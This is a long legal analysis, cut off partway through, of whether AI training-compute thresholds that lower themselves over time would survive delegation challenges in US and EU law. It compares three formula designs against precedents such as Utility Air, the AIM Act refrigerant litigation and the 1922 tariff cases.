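# Would courts uphold AI compute thresholds that update themselves? Delegation limits in the United States and the European Union

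## Three ways to lower a compute threshold, and the legal tests they would face

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties, or a presumption leading to them, apply to an AI model or its developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 chips about a year.

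President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first AI compute threshold in October 2023, at 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25, and California and New York have since enacted their own. Compute appeals to lawmakers because, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, a developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can check it afterwards, whereas nobody can reliably test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

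Several proposals would lower the compute threshold over time. Whether that is lawful is an open question, because as of December 2026 no court appears to have ruled on an AI compute threshold, fixed or moving. The AI suits that have reached court concern other laws. In April 2026, for instance, the developer xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department intervened against the state two weeks later (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). But that Act deals with automated decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters, and has no compute threshold. Guidance therefore has to come from cases about other numbers that change automatically or by agency decision.

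### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, as researchers find better architectures and training methods. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the compute needed for any given capability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train at the start could be matched three years later with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The later model would fall below the threshold, so its developer would owe none of the duties, even though the model is equally capable.

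The real pace is in dispute; *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' capacity to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. It also identifies a limit on what lowering a threshold can achieve. Once small, unmonitored clusters are enough to train a dangerous model, a regulator may set the right threshold but be unable to find the people it covers. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, compute-based rules would probably stop working altogether.

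A fixed threshold also becomes too low over time. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold eventually covers models that are no longer at the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Lowering the threshold would cover even more models. Some people therefore expect it to rise instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 threshold as one meant to increase so that it covers only a few frontier systems.

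The disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. The threshold must fall if it is meant to cover every model with a certain capability, but rise if it is meant to cover only the leading models, which use more and more compute. Heim and Koessler list further reasons for raising it, including evidence that models of a given size are safe, better defences in society, and the burden on startups and academics as they become able to afford a covered training run. If a statute requires an agency to keep a threshold up to date without specifying its purpose, the agency must decide whether to raise or lower it.

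### Three formulas

All three designs below lower the compute threshold over time so that it continues to match the same level of capability. In each, T(t) is the threshold t years after the law takes effect, and the starting value T0 is 10^26 FLOP.

A **fixed schedule** has its future values written down in advance:

T(t) = T0 × 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the halving time in years. With h = 1, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 after one year, 2.5 × 10^25 after two and 1.25 × 10^25 after three. Once the law is in force, no further judgement is needed, and a developer can calculate the threshold for any future date. Legislators must choose h in advance, however, and the effect of a wrong choice compounds. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every six months, it falls 64-fold in three years while the threshold falls eightfold, which leaves the threshold eight times too high. If progress stalls,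 the threshold keeps falling anyway. After ten yearly halvings it would reach about 10^23 FLOP, a level that more than 200 models had already met when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared, so a drafter would presumably want a floor.

A **re-estimated index** replaces the guess about the future with a measurement of the past:

T(t) = T0 / A(t)

A(t) is the measured cumulative efficiency gain since the law took effect, so A(0) = 1. The agency has to measure this gain, and its result determines who is regulated. If it finds after three years that methods have become eight times as efficient, the threshold is again 1.25 × 10^25. If it finds that they have become 27 times as efficient, tripling each year, the threshold is about 3.7 × 10^24.

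*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a similar approach, called "effective compute", which would state the threshold in base-year terms, much as economists state prices in constant dollars. A model would be covered if its compute multiplied by the efficiency gain exceeded T0, and dividing both sides by A(t) gives the formula above. The two rules are equivalent only if the same A(t) applies to every developer. If a developer still used old methods, the indexed threshold would cover weaker models from it than from its rivals, while an effective-compute rule based on each developer's own methods would not. The paper also warns that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, since the result depends on the performance measure used. The result may also depend on scale, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that measured gains vary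 strongly with the scale of the models compared.

A **reproduction-cost rule** starts from one named reference model, M:

T(t) = the least training compute with which a developer could now match M

Suppose M took 10^26 FLOP to train with the best methods of its day. If a developer could match it three years later with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, that becomes the threshold. In theory, this is the index with A(t) measured only at M's capability. In practice, the agency's task is different, because it must estimate the least compute a developer would need to match M, whether or not anyone has tried. Developers seldom set out to rebuild an old model, and they keep many of their best methods secret.

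The agency could look for newer models that happen to match M and see how much compute they took to train. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a similar comparison, found reductions in compute ranging from twofold to 400-fold, and called the method quite unreliable. The rule would also have to define a match. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can come close to M with very little compute, but only because M already exists. Many models also do better when they have longer to work on a question, so the rule would have to set how much compute each model may use to answer.

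California's legislature came close to enacting this design. In May 2024 the state Senate passed a version of SB 1047 that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as a 2024 model above that threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, interprets the second test as an attempt to future-proof the first. The second test referred to a class of models rather than a single named one, and it left developers to work out the compute figure. The State Assembly later replaced it with a $100 million cost floor, which narrowed the bill's reach, and the governor vetoed the bill.

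### Who wants updating, and who doubts it

Most writers on compute thresholds want some way of changing them. Heim and Koessler distinguish a fixed threshold that a regulator revises from one that changes by rule, and say the regulator should still be able to correct the second kind. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends letting regulators revise the threshold quickly and using capability tests to calibrate it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that any threshold written into law must be changeable, and cites pre-training compute (the compute used in a model's first and largest phase of training) as a proxy that went wrong.

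The main objection to compute thresholds is that changing the number cannot fix the measure. Hooker (2024) made an early version of this case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so hard-coded thresholds are shortsighted. Heim and Koessler answered that a threshold need only be a first filter. Regulators would use it to identify which models to examine, then use later tests to determine what the developer must do about them.

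Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, go further. They argue that if capability comes increasingly from computing at the time of use, even an expertly updated training threshold will track risk less and less well. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, shortly before the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and it performed better when given more computing time for each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) makes the same argument using repeated sampling and agentic scaffolding, the software that lets a model act in many steps.

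Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They accept that legislators may also need to revise this statutory figure, though less often, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the models do.

This objection applies equally to all three designs, because all three still count training compute. It weakens the policy case more than the legal case, at least where a legislature has written the formula, because a court reviewing a statute for excessive delegation does not ask whether Congress picked the best proxy. An agency that picks the proxy must defend its choice with reasons and evidence, and the o1 example could weaken that defense.

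### The formula and its author

Either a legislature or an agency can adopt any of the three formulas, and in the decided cases, who adopted the formula mattered at least as much as the mathematics. An agency usually has only the rulemaking power that a statute gives it. Its rule must stay within that power, follow the required procedure and survive arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which a court asks whether the agency reasoned properly from its evidence. Opponents can't challenge a statute on any of those three grounds. They can argue only that it is unconstitutional, for example because it delegates too much power.

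If Congress enacts the yearly halving, it delegates nothing, because Congress itself has set every future value. If an agency adopts the same schedule under a statute that tells it to set a threshold, a challenger can ask what authority the agency has to fix the number for years it has not yet examined. If Congress enacted the index, it would be delegating a measurement. An agency that adopted the index on its own initiative would be giving itself continuing authority to change the law by publishing a statistic.

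What the formula may refer to also depends on whether Congress or an agency writes it. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, explain that a federal regulation which adopts an outside technical standard must name a particular version and cannot follow later ones automatically. Congress can follow later versions by statute, and has done so. Federal law defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, and Congress has required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to take up future revisions of a private body's toy-safety standards. An agency would therefore have a weak legal case if it defined A(t) as whatever figure a research group next publishes. Congress would have more freedom to do so, within the constitutional limits on giving power to private bodies.

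### The American tests

The nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional rule that bars Congress from giving its legislative power to anyone else. A statute satisfies it by giving the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a phrase from a 1928 tariff case, *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States*. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court restated the test, saying that Congress must make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority.

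The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935 and both times over the National Industrial Recovery Act, a centrepiece of the New Deal. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* it rejected a section that let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced beyond state quotas but gave him no guidance on when to do so. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* it rejected his power to approve codes of "fair competition" for entire industries. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". Courts have accepted an instruction to act in a way that is "generally fair and equitable", which is much less precise than an instruction to divide 10^26 by a measured efficiency gain.

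Congress must give an agency more guidance when it delegates more power. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, Congress need not give any direction on how to define minor technical terms, but must give substantial guidance for rules that affect the whole economy. According to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Justice Kavanaugh stressed this sliding scale in his concurrence in the 2025 case. A threshold that triggers a report to the government should therefore need less guidance than one that triggers a licensing requirement.

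The test may also become stricter. In a 2019 dissent in *Gundy v. United States*, Justice Gorsuch proposed requiring Congress to make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. A formula in the statute would probably survive even that test, but a provision that simply lets an agency update the number "as needed" might not.

Procedure is a more immediate obstacle for agencies. Under notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers them before the rule binds anyone. Van Arsdale and Frazier report estimates from six months to more than four years for the process, with internal averages of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 at the Food and Drug Administration. If the compute needed for a given capability halves yearly, a threshold that was right when proposed would be nearly three times too high after 1.5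 years and about eleven times too high after 3.5.

Small revisions can go faster, and there are exceptions to the procedure. An agency may skip it for "good cause"; *Riverbend Farms* (1992), a federal appeals court case, involved a department that had used this exception for decades to issue weekly limits on crop volumes. Congress can also let an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. An automatic formula seems to offer another way to avoid repeating the procedure, because the agency takes comments once, on the formula, and then only does the calculation. The designs may differ on whether the public must get a chance to comment on each new number.

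Judges now use their own independent judgement to interpret ambiguous statutes. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, they had accepted an agency's reasonable reading, but the Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must still respect a delegation that Congress has validly made (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2024), and agencies keep substantial deference on findings of fact (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *After Chevron*, 2024). So a court would decide for itself whether a statute lets the agency lower the threshold at all, but would probably be much more reluctant to question the agency's value for A(t).

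*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* applies this to a hypothetical federal version of the May 2024 California clause. If the statute covered models as capable as those of 2024 but did not expressly empower an agency to convert that standard into a compute figure each year, any figure the agency issued would be open to legal challenge. Express authority would solve this problem, but authority to adjust a compute figure might not include authority to replace it with a capability test. Under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political weight, a court could well refuse to read the authority that broadly.

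### The European tests

EU law addresses the same problem by distinguishing two types of act, under separate articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 290 allows a law to empower the European Commission to adopt delegated acts, which amend or supplement non-essential parts of that law. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Only the Parliament and the Council can decide the essential elements, meaning the political choices, and they can reserve the right to veto a delegated act or revoke the power. Article 291 covers implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law without changing its content. Committees of member-state officials supervise the Commission's use of these acts.

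Changing a number in the text of a law amends the law, so it requires a delegated act, which is the procedure the AI Act sets for changing its 10^25 threshold. A schedule enacted by the EU legislature itself would need no Commission act, and it would fit well with legal certainty, the principle that rules must be clear, precise and foreseeable to those they bind. It would be harder to defend a single delegated act in which the Commission set a formula that then updated the threshold automatically. Parliament and Council would have only one opportunity to object to the whole series of future thresholds, and if the formula used an index or a reproduction cost, nobody could yet calculate most of them.

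## Numbers fixed by Congress: greenhouse-gas permits and the phase-down of refrigerants

A fixed schedule enacted by Congress leaves an agency less to decide than either of the other designs. Congress has written numerical limits into environmental law for decades. Two examples have led to important court rulings: a pair of permit thresholds in the Clean Air Act, and a cap on refrigerant chemicals that steps down on fixed dates.

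### A threshold that the EPA could not change

The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build or modify a "major emitting facility", which it defines as one able to emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for certain types of plant. A second programme requires an operating permit for any source able to emit 100 tons a year. These thresholds work for conventional pollutants such as sulfur dioxide but badly for carbon dioxide, because even hotels and large office buildings emit that much of it.

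That became a legal problem after 2007, when the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then set greenhouse-gas standards for new cars and concluded that these automatically brought greenhouse gases into both permit programmes. The Supreme Court reviewed that conclusion in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), and its opinion repeats the EPA's own estimates of what would follow if the statutory thresholds applied:

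| | Before | With greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications a year | about 800 | nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $12 million | over $1.5 billion |
| Sources needing an operating permit | under 15,000 | about 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of administering those | $62 million | $21 billion |

The newly covered sources would also have paid $147 billion between them to get their operating permits.

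The EPA kept greenhouse gases in the programmes but raised the thresholds. Its "Tailoring Rule" of 2010 set a threshold of 100,000 tons a year, 400 times the higher statutory figure and 1,000 times the lower. The rule also provided for the threshold to change over time. For the first half of 2011, no source would need a permit because of greenhouse gases alone. The 100,000-ton threshold would apply from July 2011, and from July 2013 the EPA might lower it, though not below 50,000 tons. The agency promised another round of rulemaking by April 2016.

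The Court rejected this by five votes to four. Justice Scalia reasoned that the phrase "any air pollutant" did not have to include greenhouse gases in these two programmes, and that the EPA's own figures showed that including them would be unreasonable. Nor could the EPA make its reading reasonable by replacing the statute's numbers. Agencies have discretion where a statute is silent or ambiguous, and "250 tons" is neither. Scalia wrote that an agency's power to carry out a law does not let it "revise clear statutory terms" just because they prove unworkable.

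The EPA also could not defend the rule as a decision about enforcement. An agency short of staff may choose which violations to pursue, but the Tailoring Rule declared that small sources could lawfully do what the statute prohibited. The difference mattered because the Act lets private citizens sue polluters, with penalties of up to $37,500 a day, and they could have sued small sources even if the EPA chose not to.

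Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, would have read an unwritten exception into the number itself. Both sides agreed that Congress had not meant to cover millions of small sources, but the majority instead read "any air pollutant" narrowly. A compute statute may have no such phrase. If it covers "any model" trained with more than T(t) FLOP, a judge who thinks the threshold has fallen too far has little to interpret narrowly. It would also be harder to argue that Congress never expected small developers to be covered, since Congress would have written the schedule that covered them.

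An agency has much more discretion when Congress does not set the number. The Clean Air Act does not specify how large an increase in emissions makes a change to a plant a "modification", so the EPA set its own figures, which the Court mentioned without objection. The Court also let the EPA require greenhouse-gas controls at plants that needed a permit anyway, and set a minimum amount of emissions that would trigger those controls, as long as it justified the figure.

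So if a statute sets the threshold at 10^26 and has no provision for changing it, the agency cannot move it in either direction. The end of *Chevron* deference does not help the agency, because the EPA lost even under *Chevron*.

### A cap that falls on fixed dates

The closest precedent for a halving schedule is the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, or AIM Act. It reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), cooling chemicals that can warm the climate hundreds to thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide does. The Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *American innovation and manufacturing* (2020), caps national production and consumption at a falling percentage of a baseline:

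| Years | Cap, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 90% |
| 2024–2028 | 60% |
| 2029–2033 | 30% |
| 2034–2035 | 20% |
| 2036 onwards | 15% |

Congress also set the formula for the baseline, which is the average yearly HFC level from 2011 to 2013, plus 15% of the 1989 level of one older family of refrigerants and 0.42% of the 1989 level of another. The Act lists a weight for each chemical, from 53 to 14,800, so that the EPA can add different HFCs together. The agency may adjust these weights after public comment, but only based on the best available science and other commonly accepted values.

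The 2029 step itself halves the limit. Overall, though, the phase-down is slow by AI standards. The Act takes until 2036 to cut HFCs by 85%, while a compute threshold that halves every year falls by 87.5% in three years.

A company may produce or import HFCs only if it holds allowances. By 1 October each year the EPA calculates how many allowances the next year's cap permits, which is arithmetic. It must also decide who gets them, and the Act gives very little direction on this. It requires the EPA to run an allowance allocation and trading programme "in accordance with this section". The EPA chose to allocate by historical market share, using each company's three best years between 2011 and 2019.

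### The challenge to the allowances

Choice Refrigerants, a small Georgia company that reclaims HFCs and invents blends of them, argued that this was an unconstitutional delegation. The D.C. Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, summarised the argument in an earlier suit: the Act gives six types of user preferential access to allowances and lets the EPA add other "essential" types, but gives no guidance on who should get the remaining allowances.

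The same court rejected the argument on 1 August 2025 in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), often called *Choice Refrigerants v. EPA*. Judge Florence Pan, writing for a three-judge panel, held that the Act "easily passes muster". Congress had modelled the Act on a 1990 law that phased out older refrigerants, under which the EPA had allocated allowances by market share. Congress evidently expected the agency to do so again, and Pan found that this history gave it enough guidance. She also reasoned that Congress need say little about a technical issue such as how to divide a capped number of allowances within one industry.

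Choice objected that the EPA might later stop using market share. Pan answered that the court would not rule on a hypothetical, and that companies could challenge such a change if the EPA made one. A second company, IGas, objected that the EPA had left 2020 out of its data. The court accepted the agency's explanation that the pandemic had made 2020 unrepresentative and that new data would disrupt the market. It did not require a study to prove the disruption.

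Nobody challenged the percentages, so the case is weaker evidence about schedules than it first appears. The lack of a challenge is still informative, because a lawyer looking for a delegation would find none in a table that Congress wrote.

The schedule was still at risk. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that Choice had nothing to gain by winning, because without the power to allocate there would be no allowances, and nobody could lawfully produce HFCs without them. The court disagreed. It thought Congress would never have enacted the cap without a way to hand out allowances, so striking down the allocation power would have meant striking down the cap too.

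The D.C. Circuit denied a rehearing in September 2025, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *RMS of Georgia, LLC, dba Choice Refrigerants v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Choice Refrigerants (2026) then petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that if the AIM Act satisfied the intelligible-principle test, the Court should reconsider the test. HARDI and PHCC (2026), trade groups for refrigerant distributors and heating contractors, urged the Court to choose a different case and warned of "devastating consequences" for the industry if the allocation power were struck down.

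The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 22 June 2026. A win for the company could have revived the nondelegation doctrine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026). The Court gave no reasons, as Clark (2026) noted in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*. Its refusal sets no precedent but leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in force.

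A statute that halved a compute threshold every year would delegate even less than the AIM Act, because its duties would apply only to developers above the threshold, with no scarce permissions to hand out. An agency might still have to settle how to count training compute, for instance whether later fine-tuning adds to the total. That question looks at least as technical as dividing refrigerant allowances, so a nondelegation challenge would be very weak.

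### What happens when the schedule stops fitting

Numbers fixed by Congress are legally secure but rigid, and the EPA ran into that rigidity in 2026. A separate part of the AIM Act lets the agency restrict particular uses of HFCs by rule, and in 2023 it did so for more than 40 subsectors. In *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), the EPA relaxed several of those restrictions. New supermarket systems may now use refrigerants with a global warming potential of up to 1,400 until 2032, up from a limit of 150 or 300, and semiconductor makers have until 2030 to change some of their cooling equipment.

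The agency could not do the same to the national cap, even though it called the Act "inherently inflationary". In its fact sheet on the change, EPA (2026), it accepts that the statutory obligations stand until Congress amends the law. Several commenters pointed out that supermarkets and others would still want HFCs while the 2029 step halved the cap, and that prices would rise. The EPA agreed that the extra demand would probably affect prices, but was unsure by how much.

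For a compute threshold the mismatch could become much larger. Suppose Congress sets T0 at 10^26 FLOP from the start of 2027 and halves it every year. At the rate that Heim and Koessler give for one A100 chip, 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week, the training runs that reach the threshold shrink as follows:

| Start of | Threshold (FLOP) | A100 chips needed to reach it in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.0 × 10^26 | about 130,000 |
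| 2030 | 1.25 × 10^25 | about 16,000 |
| 2034 | 7.8 × 10^23 | about 1,000 |
| 2038 | 4.9 × 10^22 | 64 |
| 2041 | 6.1 × 10^21 | 8 |

If an ordinary research model is one that a university group could train in four weeks on 64 such chips, the threshold would fall to that level in 2038. By 2041, a single eight-chip server could reach the threshold in the same time. An error of a factor of two in the assumed computing power would move these dates by one year, so chips four times as fast would bring 2038 forward to 2036. The halving time matters more. If the threshold halved every two years, it would not reach the research model until 2049, and if it halved every six months, it would do so in mid-2032.

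It may be right to cover a university. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, the research model of 2038 is as capable as a 10^26 FLOP model of 2027, and a law meant to cover that capability should cover it. But if progress stops at the start of 2030, the right threshold stays at 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and by 2038 the statutory one is 256 times too low. University groups would then owe duties that Congress designed for the largest AI companies, over models far weaker than the ones it had in mind, and the regulator would face something like the EPA's 6.1 million permits.

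A jump in progress would cause the opposite error and leave the threshold too high. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Utility Air*, the agency could not correct the figure on its own in either case. It could decline to enforce the law against universities, but that would reassure them only if nobody else could sue. Congress could amend the schedule, but it seldom revises such laws quickly. The U.S. Code records one amendment, in 2011, to the section of the 1990 refrigerant law that phases out hydrochlorofluorocarbons.

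### Floors, pauses and sunsets

The simplest correction a statute can include is a floor. If Congress sets a floor of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold stops falling in 2033, when a four-week run at that level would still take about 1,300 A100 chips. This raises no delegation question because Congress has chosen the number. The AIM Act also has a floor, since its cap stays at 15% from 2036. But once a compute threshold reaches its floor, it goes out of date like any other fixed threshold if algorithmic progress continues.

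A floor can also depend on data. When the EPA speeds up the HFC schedule, it may not set allowances below the share of the baseline that the country consumed in the previous year. A compute statute could similarly stop the threshold from falling below the training compute of, say, the previous year's fiftieth-largest model. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but someone would have to rank the models, so the statute would again delegate a small amount of authority.

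A pause power deals more directly with stalled progress, because the agency could suspend the next halving. *Utility Air* would not prevent this, since Congress would have expressly granted the authority. Whether the power was valid would depend on how much guidance Congress gave the agency. A bare power to suspend the schedule "when appropriate" would resemble the oil provision that the Supreme Court struck down in *Panama Refining*.

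The AIM Act's essential-use provision is a better model. It lets the EPA set allowances aside for a use of HFCs only if no safe or technically achievable substitute will be available and the supply of HFCs is too small. The EPA must consider listed factors such as cost and safety, and the allocation lasts five years at most. A compute statute could likewise allow a one-year pause if the agency finds, after public comment, that the compute needed to match a stated capability fell by less than a stated amount. A court that accepted the AIM Act's instructions on allowances would very probably accept such a pause provision. The agency would still have to defend its finding under arbitrary-and-capricious review.

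The EPA may accelerate the HFC schedule only if someone petitions for it, and the same subsection gives it no power to slow the schedule. The 1990 law, by contrast, requires the EPA to act in some cases. According to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the agency must adopt a stricter schedule if it finds that one may be necessary to protect health and the environment, if substitutes make one practicable, or if the international ozone treaty becomes stricter.

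A similar power would let a compute regulator respond to a jump in AI progress. It would also cover developers whom the enacted schedule had left out, so a court would probably want clearer statutory language and firmer limits than for a pause. Speed would also be a problem. The AIM Act gives the EPA 180 days to respond to a petition with a proposal and another year to finish the rule, about eighteen months in all.

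It is unclear who could challenge a pause. In the *Utility Air* litigation, the D.C. Circuit held that industry groups lacked standing to attack the Tailoring Rule because it only relaxed their obligations. But relaxing a rule can hurt those who prepared for it. When the EPA delayed its refrigerant deadlines, manufacturers protested that the change undermined their investments in new equipment, as HPAC reported in *AHRI* (2026). By November, the agency faced lawsuits from a refrigeration company that thought the changes too timid and from industry groups, states and environmentalists that thought they went too far, according to *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026).

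Congress can restrict such suits. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, describes a 2026 order in which the Supreme Court let the Secretary of Homeland Security keep waiving environmental laws under an immigration statute. The statute allows only constitutional claims, and the Court thought the government would likely succeed in arguing that a major-questions claim is not constitutional. The same restriction on a pause power would not bar a nondelegation claim, which is constitutional by definition.

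The statute should also say whether the schedule of halvings survives if a court strikes down the agency's power to pause it. The court would ask whether Congress would have enacted the halvings without that power, the same question that linked the HFC cap to the allowances. Legislators might well have accepted a steep schedule only because an agency could stop it.

A sunset ends the schedule on a set date unless Congress renews it. Congress delegates nothing by including one, but legislators would then have to act to keep the threshold falling, rather than to stop it. The law also needs to specify what threshold applies after the sunset. After five halvings from 2027, the threshold would be about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Freezing it there would leave a fixed number that would go out of date, while returning to 10^26 would immediately exempt every developer between the two thresholds.

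Letting an agency renew the schedule raises the same delegation question as letting it pause the schedule. The AIM Act guaranteed allowances to its six preferred uses for five years and then let the EPA extend them for up to five years at a time, but only if the conditions for an essential use still held. Congress could go further and remove the agency's choice by requiring the halvings to stop whenever an official estimate of algorithmic progress drops below a stated rate. The agency would then have no discretion over the pause, but whether the threshold fell would depend on its estimate.

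## Official estimates with automatic effect: the 1922 tariff and the 1985 deficit law

Congress has let official calculations change people's legal position before. Under a 1922 tariff law, the President raised or lowered import duties to match measured differences in production costs. Under a 1985 budget law, a deficit forecast triggered automatic spending cuts. The courts that considered the question found no excessive delegation in either law, but the Supreme Court struck down the budget law's central mechanism because it assigned the calculations to the wrong official. The tariff law is the closest precedent for a reproduction-cost rule.

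### A finding that triggers a duty

The President had less to decide under an earlier tariff, the Tariff Act of 1890, which let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides duty-free. If he found that a country exporting these goods charged "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable" duties on American products, he had to suspend the exemption for that country. Congress had already set the duties importers would then pay, including three cents a pound on coffee and ten cents on tea.

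Importers argued that this gave the President legislative power. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Field v. Clark* (1892). Congress had made the law, including the duties, and the President only had to determine whether the event that triggered them had occurred. Once he found that it had, he had to act and could choose only how long the suspension lasted.

The Court relied heavily on past practice. Early in the century, in *The Brig Aurora*, it had upheld an 1810 act that revived a trade ban against either Britain or France if the other stopped violating American neutral commerce first. President Madison's proclamation that France had stopped was enough to revive the ban against Britain. Two justices in *Field* accepted the 1810 act but thought the 1890 provision did delegate legislative power. Whether a country has withdrawn a decree is a plainer question than whether its duties are unreasonable.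 The compute needed to match a model falls between the two, because it is a quantity rather than a value judgement but is hard to observe.

A compute statute could copy the 1890 design. Congress might set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and have it drop automatically to 5 × 10^25 once an agency finds that a developer could match the reference model, M, with half the original compute. Congress would have chosen both numbers, and even the stricter nondelegation test in Justice Gorsuch's *Gundy* dissent would let Congress make a rule depend on an executive finding of fact.

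### The duty on barium dioxide

The Tariff Act of 1922 went further, because the President's finding could produce a number that appeared nowhere in the statute. Section 315 applied whenever an investigation showed that a duty did not make up the difference in production costs between the United States and the main competing country. The President then had to proclaim a new rate. In simplified form:

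new duty = American production cost − foreign production cost

The new rate could not differ from the one in the statute by more than 50%, and it took effect 30 days after the proclamation. The President could not move goods between the dutiable and duty-free lists. If the cost difference later changed or disappeared, he had to revise or withdraw the new rate. He could act only after the Tariff Commission, a federal body, had investigated, given public notice and let interested parties present evidence.

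J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Company imported barium dioxide, an industrial chemical on which Congress had set a duty of four cents a pound. In May 1924 President Coolidge found that this duty did not cover the difference between American and German production costs, and raised it to six cents, the most the Act allowed. The company challenged the extra two cents, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Company v. United States* (1928).

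Much of the company's argument was about measurement. Its lawyer said that finding the cost difference required choosing between different results at every stage. For example, if a factory makes several products together, any division of the shared costs among them is arbitrary. He added that even the customs appeals court, which had ruled against his client, had admitted that the difference could not be precise. He also attacked a clause that required the President to consider, as far as practicable, any other competitive advantages or disadvantages.

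Chief Justice Taft, writing for the Court, accepted that the difference Congress wanted to offset might be hard to measure exactly, but he thought it was "perfectly clear and perfectly intelligible". Congress doubted that its information was good enough and expected costs to change, so it stated the policy and had the President find the figures. Taft compared this to railway rates, which Congress could not set one by one and so had a commission set under a general rule that they be just and reasonable. Taft thought customs duties could work the same way, as long as Congress supplied an "intelligible principle". He upheld the section without discussing the clause on other competitive advantages.

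The government had a more practical answer to the measurement problem. Solicitor General Mitchell argued that if nobody could find the costs of an article, the law would not operate for that article. The 50% limit also made exact costs unnecessary in most cases. The duty on barium dioxide could only be between two and six cents, so any cost difference of six cents or more produced the same six-cent duty.

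A compute statute could use the same device. Suppose estimates of the compute needed to reproduce M disagree as widely as the results in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from a twofold to a 400-fold reduction. If the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP, the two extremes imply new thresholds of 5 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^23. If the law let the threshold fall by no more than half, both estimates would give 5 × 10^25, and the agency would not have to choose between them.

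One halving would use up a limit of that kind, so a drafter would probably apply it to each yearly revision instead. Each year, the agency would check whether the reproduction cost was at or below half the current threshold. If it was, the threshold would halve, no matter how much lower the cost was. The exact estimate would matter only in years of slower progress. Such a limit would leave opponents much less to argue about, although the Constitution does not seem to require one, since the Court in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* refused to demand a numeric cap even for laws that raise revenue.

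### Measuring a developer who may not exist

The Tariff Commission investigated what real producers spent. Those producers had wage bills and invoices for materials, and they could dispute the figures at a hearing. A reproduction-cost rule concerns a hypothetical developer, so there may be no such evidence.

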